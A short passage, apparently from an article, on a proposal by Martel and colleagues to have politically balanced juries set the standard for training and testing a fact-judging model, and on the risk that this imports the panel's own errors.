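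Martel and colleagues also suggest using juries of experts or ordinary people to set the standard developers use to train and test an algorithm. A politically balanced panel could judge a sample of debates, and the developer could compare the model's verdicts with the panel's, separately for facts that are awkward for each side. This would give the model's verdicts some of the panel's legitimacy, but also its errors. If most of the panel got a fact wrong, the developer would be correcting a model that was right.
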